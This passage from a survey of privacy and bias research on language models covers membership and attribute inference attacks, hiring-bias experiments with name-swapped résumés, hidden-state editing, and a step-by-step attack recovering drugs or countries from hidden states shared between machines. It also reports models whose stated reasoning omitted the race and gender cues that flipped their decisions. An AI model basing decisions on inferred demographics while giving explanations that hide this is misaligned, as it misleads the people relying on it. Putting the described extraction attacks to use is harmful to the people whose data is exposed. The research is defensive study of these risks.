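Attacks on hidden states may still work. *OLMo-Detect* didn't test them, so nobody has shown that they fail on well-matched data. *AttenMIA* (2026), which uses attention patterns, also reports large improvements over attacks on outputs. A text-only classifier and a run on a model that never trained on the texts in question would be useful controls there too.

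### A text is not a person

Suppose a local newspaper reports that João Ferreira gave a talk at a Buddhist centre. A membership inference attack can at best show whether that article was in the training data. João may instead want to know whether the model has learned anything about him.

A negative result on the article wouldn't settle this. He may appear in other articles, club newsletters and social media posts that nobody tested. The training data may also have included a reworded copy of the article, from which a model could learn the same fact. When Makhija and colleagues used a program to replace about 15% of the words in member texts, memTrace recognised only 13% to 27% of the altered texts.

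A positive result wouldn't show that the model encodes information about João Ferreira either, because the article may concern someone else with that name, or the model may have retained nothing useful from it.

Having many texts about one person can also help the attacker. Suppose an attack has an AUC of only 0.55 on a single text, and the attacker has 100 texts about the person, either all in the training data or all outside it. If the scores follow bell curves and their errors are independent, averaging them raises the AUC to about 0.90. Makhija and colleagues cite earlier research which found that attacks succeed on collections of documents but not on short passages. The gain would be smaller for a real person, because texts about someone repeat each other and a training set usually contains only some of them.

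In a game about people, step 2 would have to change so that the trainer includes either every text about a person or none, and the attacker has to say which. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* calls for changes in this direction, towards measuring what a model leaks about users and their personal information. Removing every text about a senator would be almost impossible, and the gap would be obvious anyway. The game makes more sense for private people, because the trainer could find and remove the few texts that mention them.

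### The attribute game

In the attribute game, the attacker sees only part of a record. This might be a patient's age, town and treatment, with religion missing. The trainer again picks either someone from the training data or someone else from the same population, and the attacker uses the model to guess the missing value. Yeom and colleagues measure success with the attribute advantage:

attribute advantage = accuracy on people in the training data − accuracy on people outside it

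The subtraction removes whatever the attacker could guess about anyone. But it also lets an attacker raise the score by deliberately giving wrong answers about people who seem to be outside the training data. Yeom and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that compares the attack with the best possible guess by someone who knows the population but has no access to the model. That guess is called an imputation baseline because statisticians use the same methods to impute, or fill in, missing survey values.

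The two comparisons measure different things, as an invented example shows. An attacker guesses the religion of 1,000 people whose records were in a hospital model's training data and 1,000 whose records weren't. In all three cases below, the attacker guesses correctly for 900 people in the first group.

| | Accuracy, in training data | Accuracy, outside it | Accuracy without the model | Attribute advantage | Gain over imputation |
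|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 90% | 90% | 70% | 0 | 20 points |
| Case 3 | 90% | 70% | 70% | 20 points | 20 points |

In case 1, names and home towns predict religion so well that the attacker could have used a census table instead of the model. Although the attack is 90% accurate, it reveals nothing about the training data. In case 2, the attacker had no such table and got the statistics from the model. The attacker learned something new about these people, but would have learned the same thing if any one of them had been left out of the training data. Only case 3 suggests that the model has stored facts about individuals.

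Yeom and colleagues proved that no attribute inference attack can have a higher advantage than the best possible membership attack. For example, suppose the attacker in case 3 already knows everyone's religion and wants to find out who was in the training data. They can call someone a member whenever the attribute attack guesses that person's religion correctly. This gives a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 70%, so the membership advantage is also 20 points. The modest results of strong membership attacks are therefore mildly reassuring about facts that appear in a single text, but less so about facts that appear in thousands.

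### Do attribute attacks beat a good guess?

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared published attacks with imputation on US census records and Texas hospital records. The models were small neural networks that predicted a person's income bracket or a patient's surgical procedure. In three out of four comparisons, three of the four attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. The fourth attack did better, but it partly relied on imputation and was only about as accurate as imputation alone.

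They then gave the attacker access to the inside of the model. For the hospital data, they looked for the ten neurons whose activity was most closely correlated with Hispanic ethnicity, and used these neurons to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic out of 10,000. This is close to training a probe. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic. The table shows the share of the chosen 100 who were, depending on how many other patients' records the attacker already held:

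| Records the attacker holds | Imputation alone | With the model's outputs | With the model's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from the model. An attacker with only 50 did no better than picking patients at random without the model, but using its neurons raised their success rate to 50%. Even so, Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the attacks mainly reveal the statistics of the training data, as in case 2, and that the risk is about the same for people whose records weren't in that data.

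If a probe reads the right religion from the hidden state at someone's name, its accuracy could come from any of the three cases. A high score on people outside the probe's own training data doesn't show which, because those people may still have been in the language model's training data. The best comparison would be with people who certainly weren't in the language model's training data, and with a guesser who has only names and public statistics. The tests with invented people use the same reasoning, but real people outside the training data also have true attributes to check against.

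### Harm from a correct guess

Some researchers see case 2 as ordinary science. In their view, a model that has learned how religion varies by region has learned a fact about the world, and no individual has lost privacy. Jayaraman and Evans disagree, citing the computer scientist Graham Cormode. They count it as a privacy risk when a model lets someone infer a person's private attributes more accurately, whether or not that person was in the training data.

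From the affected person's point of view, this is hard to dispute. An employer who correctly guesses that an applicant is gay can discriminate whether the model memorized a news article or inferred this from patterns in the applicant's writing. A wrong guess can do the same damage. An employer with no data of their own is like the attacker with 50 records, who gains the most from access to a model.

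The source still matters for choosing a remedy. Deleting someone's records, or retraining the model without them, can remove a stored association but can't stop a guess based on other people's data. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can change the model, has the same limitation. It caps the membership advantage, for example at e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.11, when the privacy parameter ε is 0.1. But Jayaraman and Evans found that it didn't prevent their attacks, because the attacks relied on statistics that didn't depend on any single record.

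A person's writing is an especially rich source for guessing their attributes, since the guesser needs neither a name nor any stored facts about them. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) tested this on more than a million Reddit comments by users who had stated their gender, age, country or personality type elsewhere on the site. A small embedding model turned each comment into a list of numbers, and simple classifiers predicted the attributes from those numbers.

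They used the F1 score, averaged over the possible answers, to measure how much better the classifiers did than always guessing the most common answer. A perfect classifier scores 1, while always giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question scores at most 0.5.

| Attribute | Average improvement in F1 |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 |
| Living in or coming from the US | 0.25 |
| Under 25 | 0.24 |
| Four personality traits | 0.20–0.23 |

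These averages slightly overstate how well the method works, because Agarwalla and Sayer first searched for combinations of forum and attribute that looked promising. Some comments also stated the attribute outright, with phrases such as "I'm a single male". Forums about money and basic income were among the most revealing, perhaps because people there describe their own circumstances, while a forum devoted to one personality type was among the least revealing. As with senators, the scores are most meaningful if no author appears in both the training and test data.

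Agarwalla and Sayer suggest that large language models could probably infer more than their small classifiers did. They didn't test this, but the results from Tam's probes on single tweets and from the edited records in *InferPriv* also suggest it. Neither result depended on stored facts about the person.

Attribute inference from writing also doesn't depend on membership. A model may correctly guess an author's age from a comment written after training ended, even though the membership advantage is zero because the comment can't have been in the training data.

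### Names in a clinical model

Most personal data in a web-trained model was already public somewhere. Models trained on hospital notes are a harder case because the notes are private. *Named Entity Inference Attacks on Clinical LLMs* (Sutton, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studies AnonCAT, a model that protects patients by finding names and other identifying details in clinical text so that a hospital can remove them. AnonCAT has to be trained on notes that still contain those details.

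AnonCAT builds on RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. Sutton and colleagues designed an attack to recover names and other sensitive details from the notes AnonCAT was trained on. They examined what happens when the attacker generates many candidate names, how much the attack changes with access to the model's internals, and how far differential privacy protects against it.

An attacker can try to extract the names of people in the training data. This attack falls between membership inference, which starts with a text and tests whether it was in the training data, and attribute inference, which starts with a person and infers something about them, such as their religion. If the model was trained on a hospital's records, a name alone can reveal private information, because it may show that the person was a patient there.

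Any model trained on English text will suggest common names such as "Smith" when a name is missing, so recovering "Smith" proves very little. A fair baseline would be a similar model that never trained on the hospital's notes. A rare full name that only the hospital's model produces would be strong evidence that the name appeared in the notes, though it could belong to a doctor or a relative. The name also wouldn't reveal the person's illness unless the attacker could connect it to the rest of the note.

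### What the attacks can establish about a named person

Take João Ferreira again, and a model that may have learned his religion. Each attack could give a positive result for reasons that have different consequences for him:

| Result | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper article about his talk was in the training data | The model trained on one text that links his name to Buddhism | Whether the model retained the link, and whether he is a Buddhist |
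| Texts about him were in the training data | The model had a chance to learn about him | Which of his attributes it learned, if any |
| The model guesses religion better for people in its training data than for similar people outside it | It has stored something about some of those people | Whether he is one of them |
| The model guesses religion equally well for both groups, and better than imputation | It gives the attacker useful statistics about people like him | Nothing about stored facts, but the guess about him may still be right |
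| The hospital model produces his full name, and a similar model doesn't | His name was probably in the notes | Whether he was a patient, and what he was treated for |

The last column is long because the games measure averages over many records, while João's question is about one person. To answer it, an attacker or auditor would need evidence specific to him, such as a correct answer from the model about him that his name doesn't suggest and that the model doesn't give for his namesakes.

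None of these results would show whether the hidden state at his name encodes his religion. An attribute inference attack that works through a model's answers shows only what the model discloses, and it could fail even if a probe could read his religion from that hidden state.

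## When an encoded attribute changes an answer

A probe's score would be the same even if every later layer ignored the attribute. To find out whether a model uses an attribute, researchers have to change the attribute and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing one thing at a time

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Researchers swap the name on a résumé, keep the rest the same, and compare the model's answers. A consistent difference shows that the model uses something about the name, but a name can suggest gender, ethnicity, age and social class at once. The new name may also have more tokens than the one it replaces.

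Changing the hidden state is more specific. Researchers run the model on the same prompt, but at a chosen layer they alter the part of the hidden state that lies along the attribute's direction. They can remove that part, set it to a neutral value, increase or decrease it, or replace it with the value from another prompt. The rest of the hidden state stays the same, so any change in the answer must come from the edit.

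Such edits can still mislead. A large edit may change the answer by damaging the model, so researchers compare it with an equally large edit in a random direction. If an edit changes nothing, the model may have a copy of the attribute elsewhere, or the researchers may have picked the wrong direction. A good check is to find a second task in which the same edit does change the output.

### Résumés that differ only in the name

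Karvonen and Marks used both methods. They took 111 real résumés from people in information technology, varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. This instruction had four versions, from a short legal reminder to a long statement about fairness, and the main results are averages across all four.

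With a simple prompt, the anti-bias instructions kept the groups' interview rates within about 2 percentage points of each other. The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Across models and settings the gap reached 12 points, and with particular anti-bias instructions it reached 15.

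Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but deleting that language left the gap about as large. The gap also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

It was hard to predict which prompts would produce a gap. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no straight away. The gap vanished when they wrote brief reasoning first, and returned when the prompt also demanded the top 10%. (For that last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.)

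Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had extra training in reasoning. In the setting they examined, it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the name changed its decision on 63 résumés, and demographics did not come up in its reasoning for any of them.

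In one of these pairs, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé. Its reasoning for both listed about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree, a military background and an outdated format, but it described Williams's skills as transferable and Baker's background as something that might keep him out of the top tier. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so someone reviewing one candidate at a time would find nothing to object to. A single flip could be chance on a borderline résumé. The evidence of bias is that most of the flips went in the same direction.

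### When a college replaces the name

In another test, Karvonen and Marks used résumés without names and added one line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of similar standing in the same two cities. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

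A person's college can indicate prestige and social background as well as race, and Morehouse, a men's college, also indicates gender. The comparison alone therefore can't show that models inferred race from the college and used it in their answers. To show that, the researchers needed to change the hidden states.

### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Their method, affine concept editing, moves every hidden state to a neutral point on the race and gender directions. They found these directions with a separate set of short scenarios written by a language model, about decisions such as hiring and credit. At each layer, the method has four steps:

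1. Average the hidden states over all tokens for each of two groups, such as Black and white people. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation σ, so that numbers that vary a lot don't dominate. Then scale the result to length 1: d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001), and u = d / ‖d‖.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction: b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u).
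4. While the model runs, move each hidden state v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b) u.

The model makes this correction for both race and gender at every token and every layer.

In another example with two-number hidden states, the group averages are (2, 1) and (−1, −2), and the standard deviations are 3 and 4. The difference between the averages is (3, 3). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 0.75), and scaling to length 1 gives u = (0.8, 0.6). The averages score 2.2 and −2.0 along u, so the midpoint b is 0.1. A hidden state at (2, 1) scores 2.1 above b, so the edit subtracts 2.1 × (0.8, 0.6) and moves it to (0.32, −0.26). A hidden state at (−1, −2) moves to (0.68, −0.74). Both now score 0.1.

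The two edited states have the same score along u, but they aren't identical, so a new probe might still tell the groups apart. The edit can therefore test whether a decision depends on u, but it doesn't necessarily erase the attribute. Karvonen and Marks aimed to neutralise the effect of race and gender on decisions, and they note that the model may still represent both.

The edit reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It worked even in the college test, although the researchers had derived the directions from unrelated scenarios. This is their best evidence that the model was responding to race in that test, because the directions must encode something the names and the colleges have in common.

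The edit also had costs. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of all candidates the models accepted with realistic prompts:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
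| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

A cruder edit, which set the scores to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. With the midpoint edit and simple prompts, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes with realistic prompts mainly to correcting the bias. That can't be the whole explanation for Gemma 3 12B. Even if its race and gender gaps were both 12 points, and the edit closed them by raising the lower groups, the average acceptance rate would rise by only 12 points, but it rose by 13.5. The edit probably also affected how strict the model was in some other way.

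Still, this is strong evidence that the open models use the race and gender they encode. It doesn't show where in the model this happens, because the edit covers every layer and token. It also doesn't show that the closed models work the same way, since the researchers could only change their prompts. The candidates' names were invented, so the encoded race and gender are guesses based on those names. The results therefore don't show whether a model would penalize a real applicant for a stored fact about them, such as a religion mentioned in an old news article.

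### Race subspaces that depend on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applicants. The bias differed from the pattern in Karvonen and Marks's results. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names, 58% with Asian names, 52% with Latino names and 50% with Black names. Telling it not to discriminate made the differences larger, and several other wordings made it reject everyone.

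They then looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that together encode race. Suppose the model reads about two applicants, Connor and Lakesha, who have different qualifications. The researchers build a mixed hidden state from the two:

mixed state = part of Connor's state outside the subspace + part of Lakesha's state inside it

They trained the subspace so that the mixed state would produce the answer the model gives when Connor's application has Lakesha's name on it. For new pairs of applicants, Gemma's output matched that answer in up to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best results came from the final token of the prompt, in the middle layers.

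To reduce the bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. They measured bias by how much decisions varied across the four racial groups for applicants with the same qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 50. In admissions, Gemma's score fell from 13.5 to 5.8. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size, 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. The bias score fell to zero, but only because Gemma rejected everyone. A low bias score therefore means little unless the model still accepts a sensible number of people.

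The subspace from the admissions task worked in some settings but not in others:

| Where they used it | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
| Admissions, with race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |

With the bulleted list, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41% to about 4% after the edit. When race was stated outright, averaging the entire hidden state reduced the bias just as well, so targeting the subspace had no clear advantage. The race subspace found separately in Llama generalized even less well to new settings.

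Stating the race also reversed the gap in Gemma's acceptance rates, to 19% for white applicants and 57% for Black applicants. An attribute can therefore have opposite effects on the same model's answers, depending on whether it is stated or inferred from a name.

It is unclear why Karvonen and Marks's directions carried over to new prompts and these subspaces didn't. Karvonen and Marks used models several times larger and edited every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the final token. The training may also matter, because a subspace trained to change decisions at the final token, where the model is forming its answer, may capture part of the model's tendency to answer yes or no to that prompt. Karvonen and Marks's directions, which are differences between two groups' averages over many tokens, are less tied to a particular decision.

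### An identity the model encodes but doesn't need

An attribute can also be easy to recover from a model's hidden states without affecting its answer. In *Mechanistic Auditing of Privacy Retention in LLM Summarization*, a master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington, Begum (2026) had two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters summarise news articles and replace a person's name with the placeholder "PERSON". Linear methods could still recover the person's identity from the hidden states while the model was writing the placeholder.

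Begum then removed the identity-related signal from the hidden state that the model used to predict the next token. The model could still produce the placeholder just as well, but when the task was to write the real name, the same edit made the model much worse at predicting it. This drop shows that the edit removed something the model uses to write the name.

This makes sense because the placeholder is the same for everyone, so the model needs to represent that a person's name belongs there, but not whose. The result is limited to that step, and identity could still affect the rest of the summary, such as which of the person's actions it includes. The hidden states also remain a privacy risk if someone can see them, even if the summary is anonymous.

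How well a model encodes an attribute may be a poor guide to how much the attribute affects its answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, gave Mistral 7B descriptions of demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, and had it predict their answers to American opinion surveys. Groups with similar opinions tended to have similar representations inside the model, and the differences between representations correlated with the real differences in opinion at values as high as 0.63. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the predictions by less than 2% of their average error.

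Robbani also copied the outputs of all 32 attention heads in a layer from one group's prompt to another's. The effect was clearest for combinations of race and political ideology, which the model represented less accurately than most. For the combinations it represented best, no effect remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With only 12 pairs of groups for each combination, the experiment could easily have missed small effects.

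### Recognising a group without stereotyping it

If a model uses an attribute in both harmful and legitimate ways, it would be useful to stop only the harmful use. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried this on Gemma 2 9B with sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into features. They tested recognition by asking the model to match names to a race or gender, and stereotyping by asking it to match professions to a race or gender. Then they switched off features and measured the effect on both tasks.

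Switching off the features that most affected the model's answers about names and race reduced racial stereotyping by 34% and accuracy on names by only 2%. For gender, the same approach reduced stereotyping by 6% and slightly improved accuracy. Many of these features responded to formal or technical language, not to explicit mentions of race or gender. The model therefore seems to use partly different mechanisms to recognise groups and to stereotype professions.

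As in Nguyen and Tan's experiments, a method that worked in one task could fail in another. This one failed for education. When the researchers switched off the features with the most effect on which degree the model assigned to each profession, education bias rose by 75.5%, because the model gave nearly every profession a bachelor's degree. Switching off features chosen for their correlation with each education level reduced the bias by 31%. But choosing features by correlation worked badly for race, where switching off one such set cut accuracy on names by 14.5% and barely reduced stereotyping.

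### Deleting a name and asking the model to ignore it

Companies that use a model through an API can't edit its hidden states, but they can change the prompt. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompt changes in Japanese. The researchers converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and made 24 versions of each, using 12 male and 12 female first names with the surname Sato. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the candidates from 1 to 10.

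Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and too small to distinguish from chance in Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name, reduced the gap by only 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed almost all of the gap.

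The design guaranteed this second result, because without the name the male and female versions of each prompt were identical and only random variation could separate their scores. The result confirms that the name caused the gap in these prompts, but real résumés contain other cues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models inferred ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages listed on résumés without names, and could often infer gender from hobbies. *Beyond the Name* (2026) kept the languages constant, and models still identified the intended group in about 76% of cases. Deleting the name can also cause new problems, since GPT-4o refused to rate 42% of the Japanese résumés with the placeholder.

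The failure of the instruction is more informative. The model was explicitly told to ignore the name, but the name still affected the score. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, though, and another might have worked better.

### Why an attribute matters in one task and not in another

How much an encoded attribute changes an answer depends partly on how close the decision is. Suppose a name adds 0.4 to the score that a model turns into a probability of answering yes. A probability of 50% rises to 60%, but a probability of 95% rises only to about 97%. The model uses the name to the same extent in both cases, but the first change is much easier to detect.

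This probably explains some of the difference between simple and realistic prompts in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. The open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates with simple prompts, which left little room for a gap, and 40% to 83% with realistic ones. But it can't explain all of the difference for Mistral, where a push large enough to cause an 11-point gap at the lower acceptance rate would cause a gap of about 5 points at the higher one. The actual gap there was 2 points. The realistic prompt seems to have made the model use race more, as well as making the effect easier to see.

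How much a name changes an answer also depends on the kind of output. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés that differed only in the name. Three sentences of each summary gave facts from the résumé, and the fourth judged how well the candidate suited the job. The judgement varied more with the name than the facts did, because the model could copy the facts from the résumé. When GPT-4o mini scored candidates from the fourth sentence alone, the scores for the same résumé under eight names differed by at least 2 points out of 10 in 14% of cases, compared with 5% when it scored the original résumés.

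No group consistently gained or lost from the judgement sentences, however. In most cases where changing the name made an unusually large difference, rerunning the model with the same name also made one. Some outputs are so unstable that almost any change, including a new name, will alter them. Swaps between racial groups caused large differences more often than swaps within a group, so race may play some part. But a changed answer after a single swap is weak evidence that the model used race.

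An attribute can also affect an intermediate estimate that only some tasks use. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction for the model's estimate of the user's expertise. They compared hidden states for sentences in which the user claimed long experience with those in which the user claimed to be a beginner. Stating a race or gender after a work question often moved the hidden state along this direction but had little effect on the complexity of the model's answer.

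The same direction did affect hiring decisions. When Fuentes and Mueller pushed Gemma 2 2B towards "expert", the share of candidates it accepted rose from 50% to 75%, and when they pushed it towards "novice", the share fell to 25%. A shift that makes no visible difference to an explanation could therefore matter in a hiring decision. But Fuentes and Mueller chose the size of the push, which may have been much larger than the shift that a stated race or gender causes.

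Finally, other information can make an attribute less useful. In two of the three models, the differences between demographic groups on the expertise direction usually shrank when users also stated a relevant profession. Good evidence of someone's competence makes a guess based on demographics less useful. Similarly, a senator's politics may not affect a summary of a speech about highway funding, because the speech contains everything needed for the summary. The senator's politics could still affect an answer about whether the senator's cost estimates are trustworthy, if the speech contains little evidence about that.

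## Hidden states that are stored or shared outside the model

If a system stores a hidden state or sends it to another machine, anyone who obtains the hidden state can try to read the attributes it encodes. A person's attributes can become known this way even if the original text is well protected and the model's answer does not reveal them.

### How hidden states leave the model

Some systems store vectors so that they can search documents. An embedding model turns each document into a single vector, and the system finds similar documents by looking for nearby vectors. Many companies use a separate model to produce these vectors, but a system can also produce them by averaging the hidden states of the language model it already runs.

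Providers also use prompt caching, which stores part of the model's work on a prompt so that it can process a later prompt faster if that prompt begins with the same text. OpenAI says its cache holds key and value tensors, not the tokens themselves. Each attention layer calculates these tensors from the hidden states. According to Microsoft's *prompt caching* page, the company normally clears such caches within an hour of their last use, but an extended option keeps them for up to 24 hours. The cache gives the provider no new information, since the provider receives the prompt anyway, but it is a second copy of private information that a text search for names or diagnoses would miss.

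Hidden states can also go to other organisations. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of outside auditors, who may use hidden states to detect factual errors or misuse, and services that split a large model across several machines. Each machine runs some of the layers and passes its hidden states to the next.

### Race in vectors made from hospital notes

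In the hospital study mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues tested a second vector besides the averaged one. Their model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay, from a prompt of up to about 1,000 tokens with no field for race. Just before the model started writing, they saved two vectors from its final layer:

- the hidden state at the last token of the prompt
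- the average of the hidden states at all the prompt's tokens

They trained probes on 20,000 cases and tested them on 2,500 cases from patients not in the training set. Each set had equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other patients, so chance accuracy was 20%. A linear probe identified the recorded group only about 23% of the time from the last token, compared with 32% from the average.

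The notes were deidentified, so the model had no patient names to link to stored facts or to guess race from. The probes must have relied on other cues in the notes, which Liu and colleagues suggest could include other illnesses, social history, medications and patterns of care. The average probably encodes more about race than the last token because it can combine weak cues from throughout the notes, while the last token's hidden state is mainly used to predict the first word of the summary.

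A score of 32% reveals little about any one patient. Asian patients, for example, account for 3.3% of the full set of records. If the probe's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong groups, it labels 32% of Asian patients and 17% of all other patients as Asian. A patient labeled Asian then has about a 6% chance of being Asian.

The results for sex were much stronger. A probe on the averaged vector identified the patient's recorded sex 99.7% of the time, where chance was 50%. The dataset included only notes with a "Sex" section, so many of the prompts probably stated the answer. Averaging the hidden states of a long prompt doesn't hide a fact like this.

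### Training one vector to hide race

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove race from the last-token vector with a method called SurfaceLoRA. It leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small set of extra weights, called LoRA adapters. During training, a classifier tries to predict the patient's race from the last-token vector. The classifier and the adapters have different goals:

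classifier: minimise the race loss

adapters: minimise the summary loss − λ × the race loss

The race loss is high when the classifier predicts race badly, so the adapters learn to produce good summaries while making race harder to predict. λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding race.

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the loss. Suppose raising one adapter weight would make race easier to predict. Training the classifier and adapters together would normally raise that weight. SurfaceLoRA places a gradient-reversal layer between the classifier and the model. This layer flips the sign of the gradient and multiplies it by λ, so training lowers the weight instead.

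The table shows the accuracy of linear probes before and after this training. For sex, the researchers used a more flexible classifier during training.

| Attribute and vector | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, last token | 20% | About 23% | 20.3% |
| Race, average | 20% | About 32% | About 32% |
| Sex, last token | 50% | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Sex, average | 50% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

After this training, the summaries overlapped with the clinicians' own almost as much as they did after ordinary fine-tuning (ROUGE-L scores of 14.5 and 14.9). But the training barely reduced the race cues in the averaged vectors. It penalised race cues only at the last token, so the adapters could reduce the penalty by carrying fewer cues there from the rest of the prompt.

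Even the result for race at the last token is less certain than it looks. The researchers chose λ = 0.02 and stopped after 1,200 training steps because that version did well on a separate validation set, where the probe's accuracy was 22.3%. With 2,500 cases, chance typically moves a score by about 0.8 points, so the true figure is probably nearer 21% than 20%. After another 800 steps, accuracy on the test patients rose back to 22.7%. With λ raised to 0.5, the probe still scored 22.8% by the end of training, and ROUGE-L had fallen to 7.2.

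Liu and colleagues also targeted the averaged vector in training, using a more flexible classifier. The lowest accuracy they reached was 30.8%. Telling the model to stay neutral about demographics left the last-token score at about 23% and caused 46% of the summaries to include words such as "race" or "ethnicity".

Training the model to hide race at the last token didn't hide it in the summaries. The classifier that read only the generated text scored about 30% before this training and almost as high after it. The model attends to the whole prompt as it writes, so cues can reach the summary without being in the last-token vector. A hospital that exported the averaged vectors would therefore gain little from a test that covered only the last token.

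### When several machines share a model

Liu and colleagues needed thousands of labelled patients to train their probes. *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker in a split system does not need labelled data. The attacker runs some of the model's layers honestly and examines the hidden states that arrive from the previous machine. Given a list of candidate words, such as ten drugs, the attacker tries to identify which one is in the user's prompt.

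The attack has four steps:

1. Run each candidate word through the earlier layers and average the hidden states of its tokens.
2. Remove the few directions that dominate the hidden states of the user's prompt, from both the prompt and the candidates.
3. Slide a window along the prompt, as many tokens long as the candidate, and average the hidden states inside it.
4. Choose the candidate whose vector is most similar to any of its windows.

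Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Step 2 matters because hidden states often share a large common component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but without the shared 10 they point in opposite directions. Step 3 handles words that the tokenizer splits, such as "Amoxicillin", which becomes "Am", "oxic" and "illin".

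The researchers tried this on prescription records, where the target was the drug, and on airline reviews, where the target was the reviewer's country. Each test had ten candidates, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Both models in the table have 36 layers.

| Model | Layer | Drug | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-large | 6 | 66% | 98% |
| GPT-large | 18 | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-large | 30 | At least 99% | 74% |
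| Qwen3 4B | 6 | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B | 18 | 64% | 23% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30 | At least 99% | 83% |

Using hidden states from a deeper layer therefore does not by itself prevent the attack. Drugs were easiest to identify in late layers, while the pattern for countries differed between the models. Without step 2, accuracy fell to 10–15% in the settings the researchers tested. In a third dataset, which contained legal judgments, the attack identified the relevant article of law in 45% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and layer.

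The attack recovers a drug or country that the user typed in the prompt, although Lyu and colleagues call this attribute inference. The results don't show that it could find an illness that the prompt only hints at. The attack also always chooses one of the candidates, so it would name a drug even if the prompt mentioned none. Adding noise to the hidden states pushed the attack towards chance, but it also seriously harmed the model's performance on an ordinary classification task.

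### Rebuilding the prompt from its hidden states

An attacker may not need a list of candidates. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts give a transformer different sequences of hidden states. The proof has some conditions, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that GPT-2 meets them all. Under these conditions, only one prompt matches a given sequence of hidden states, and the difficulty is finding it efficiently.

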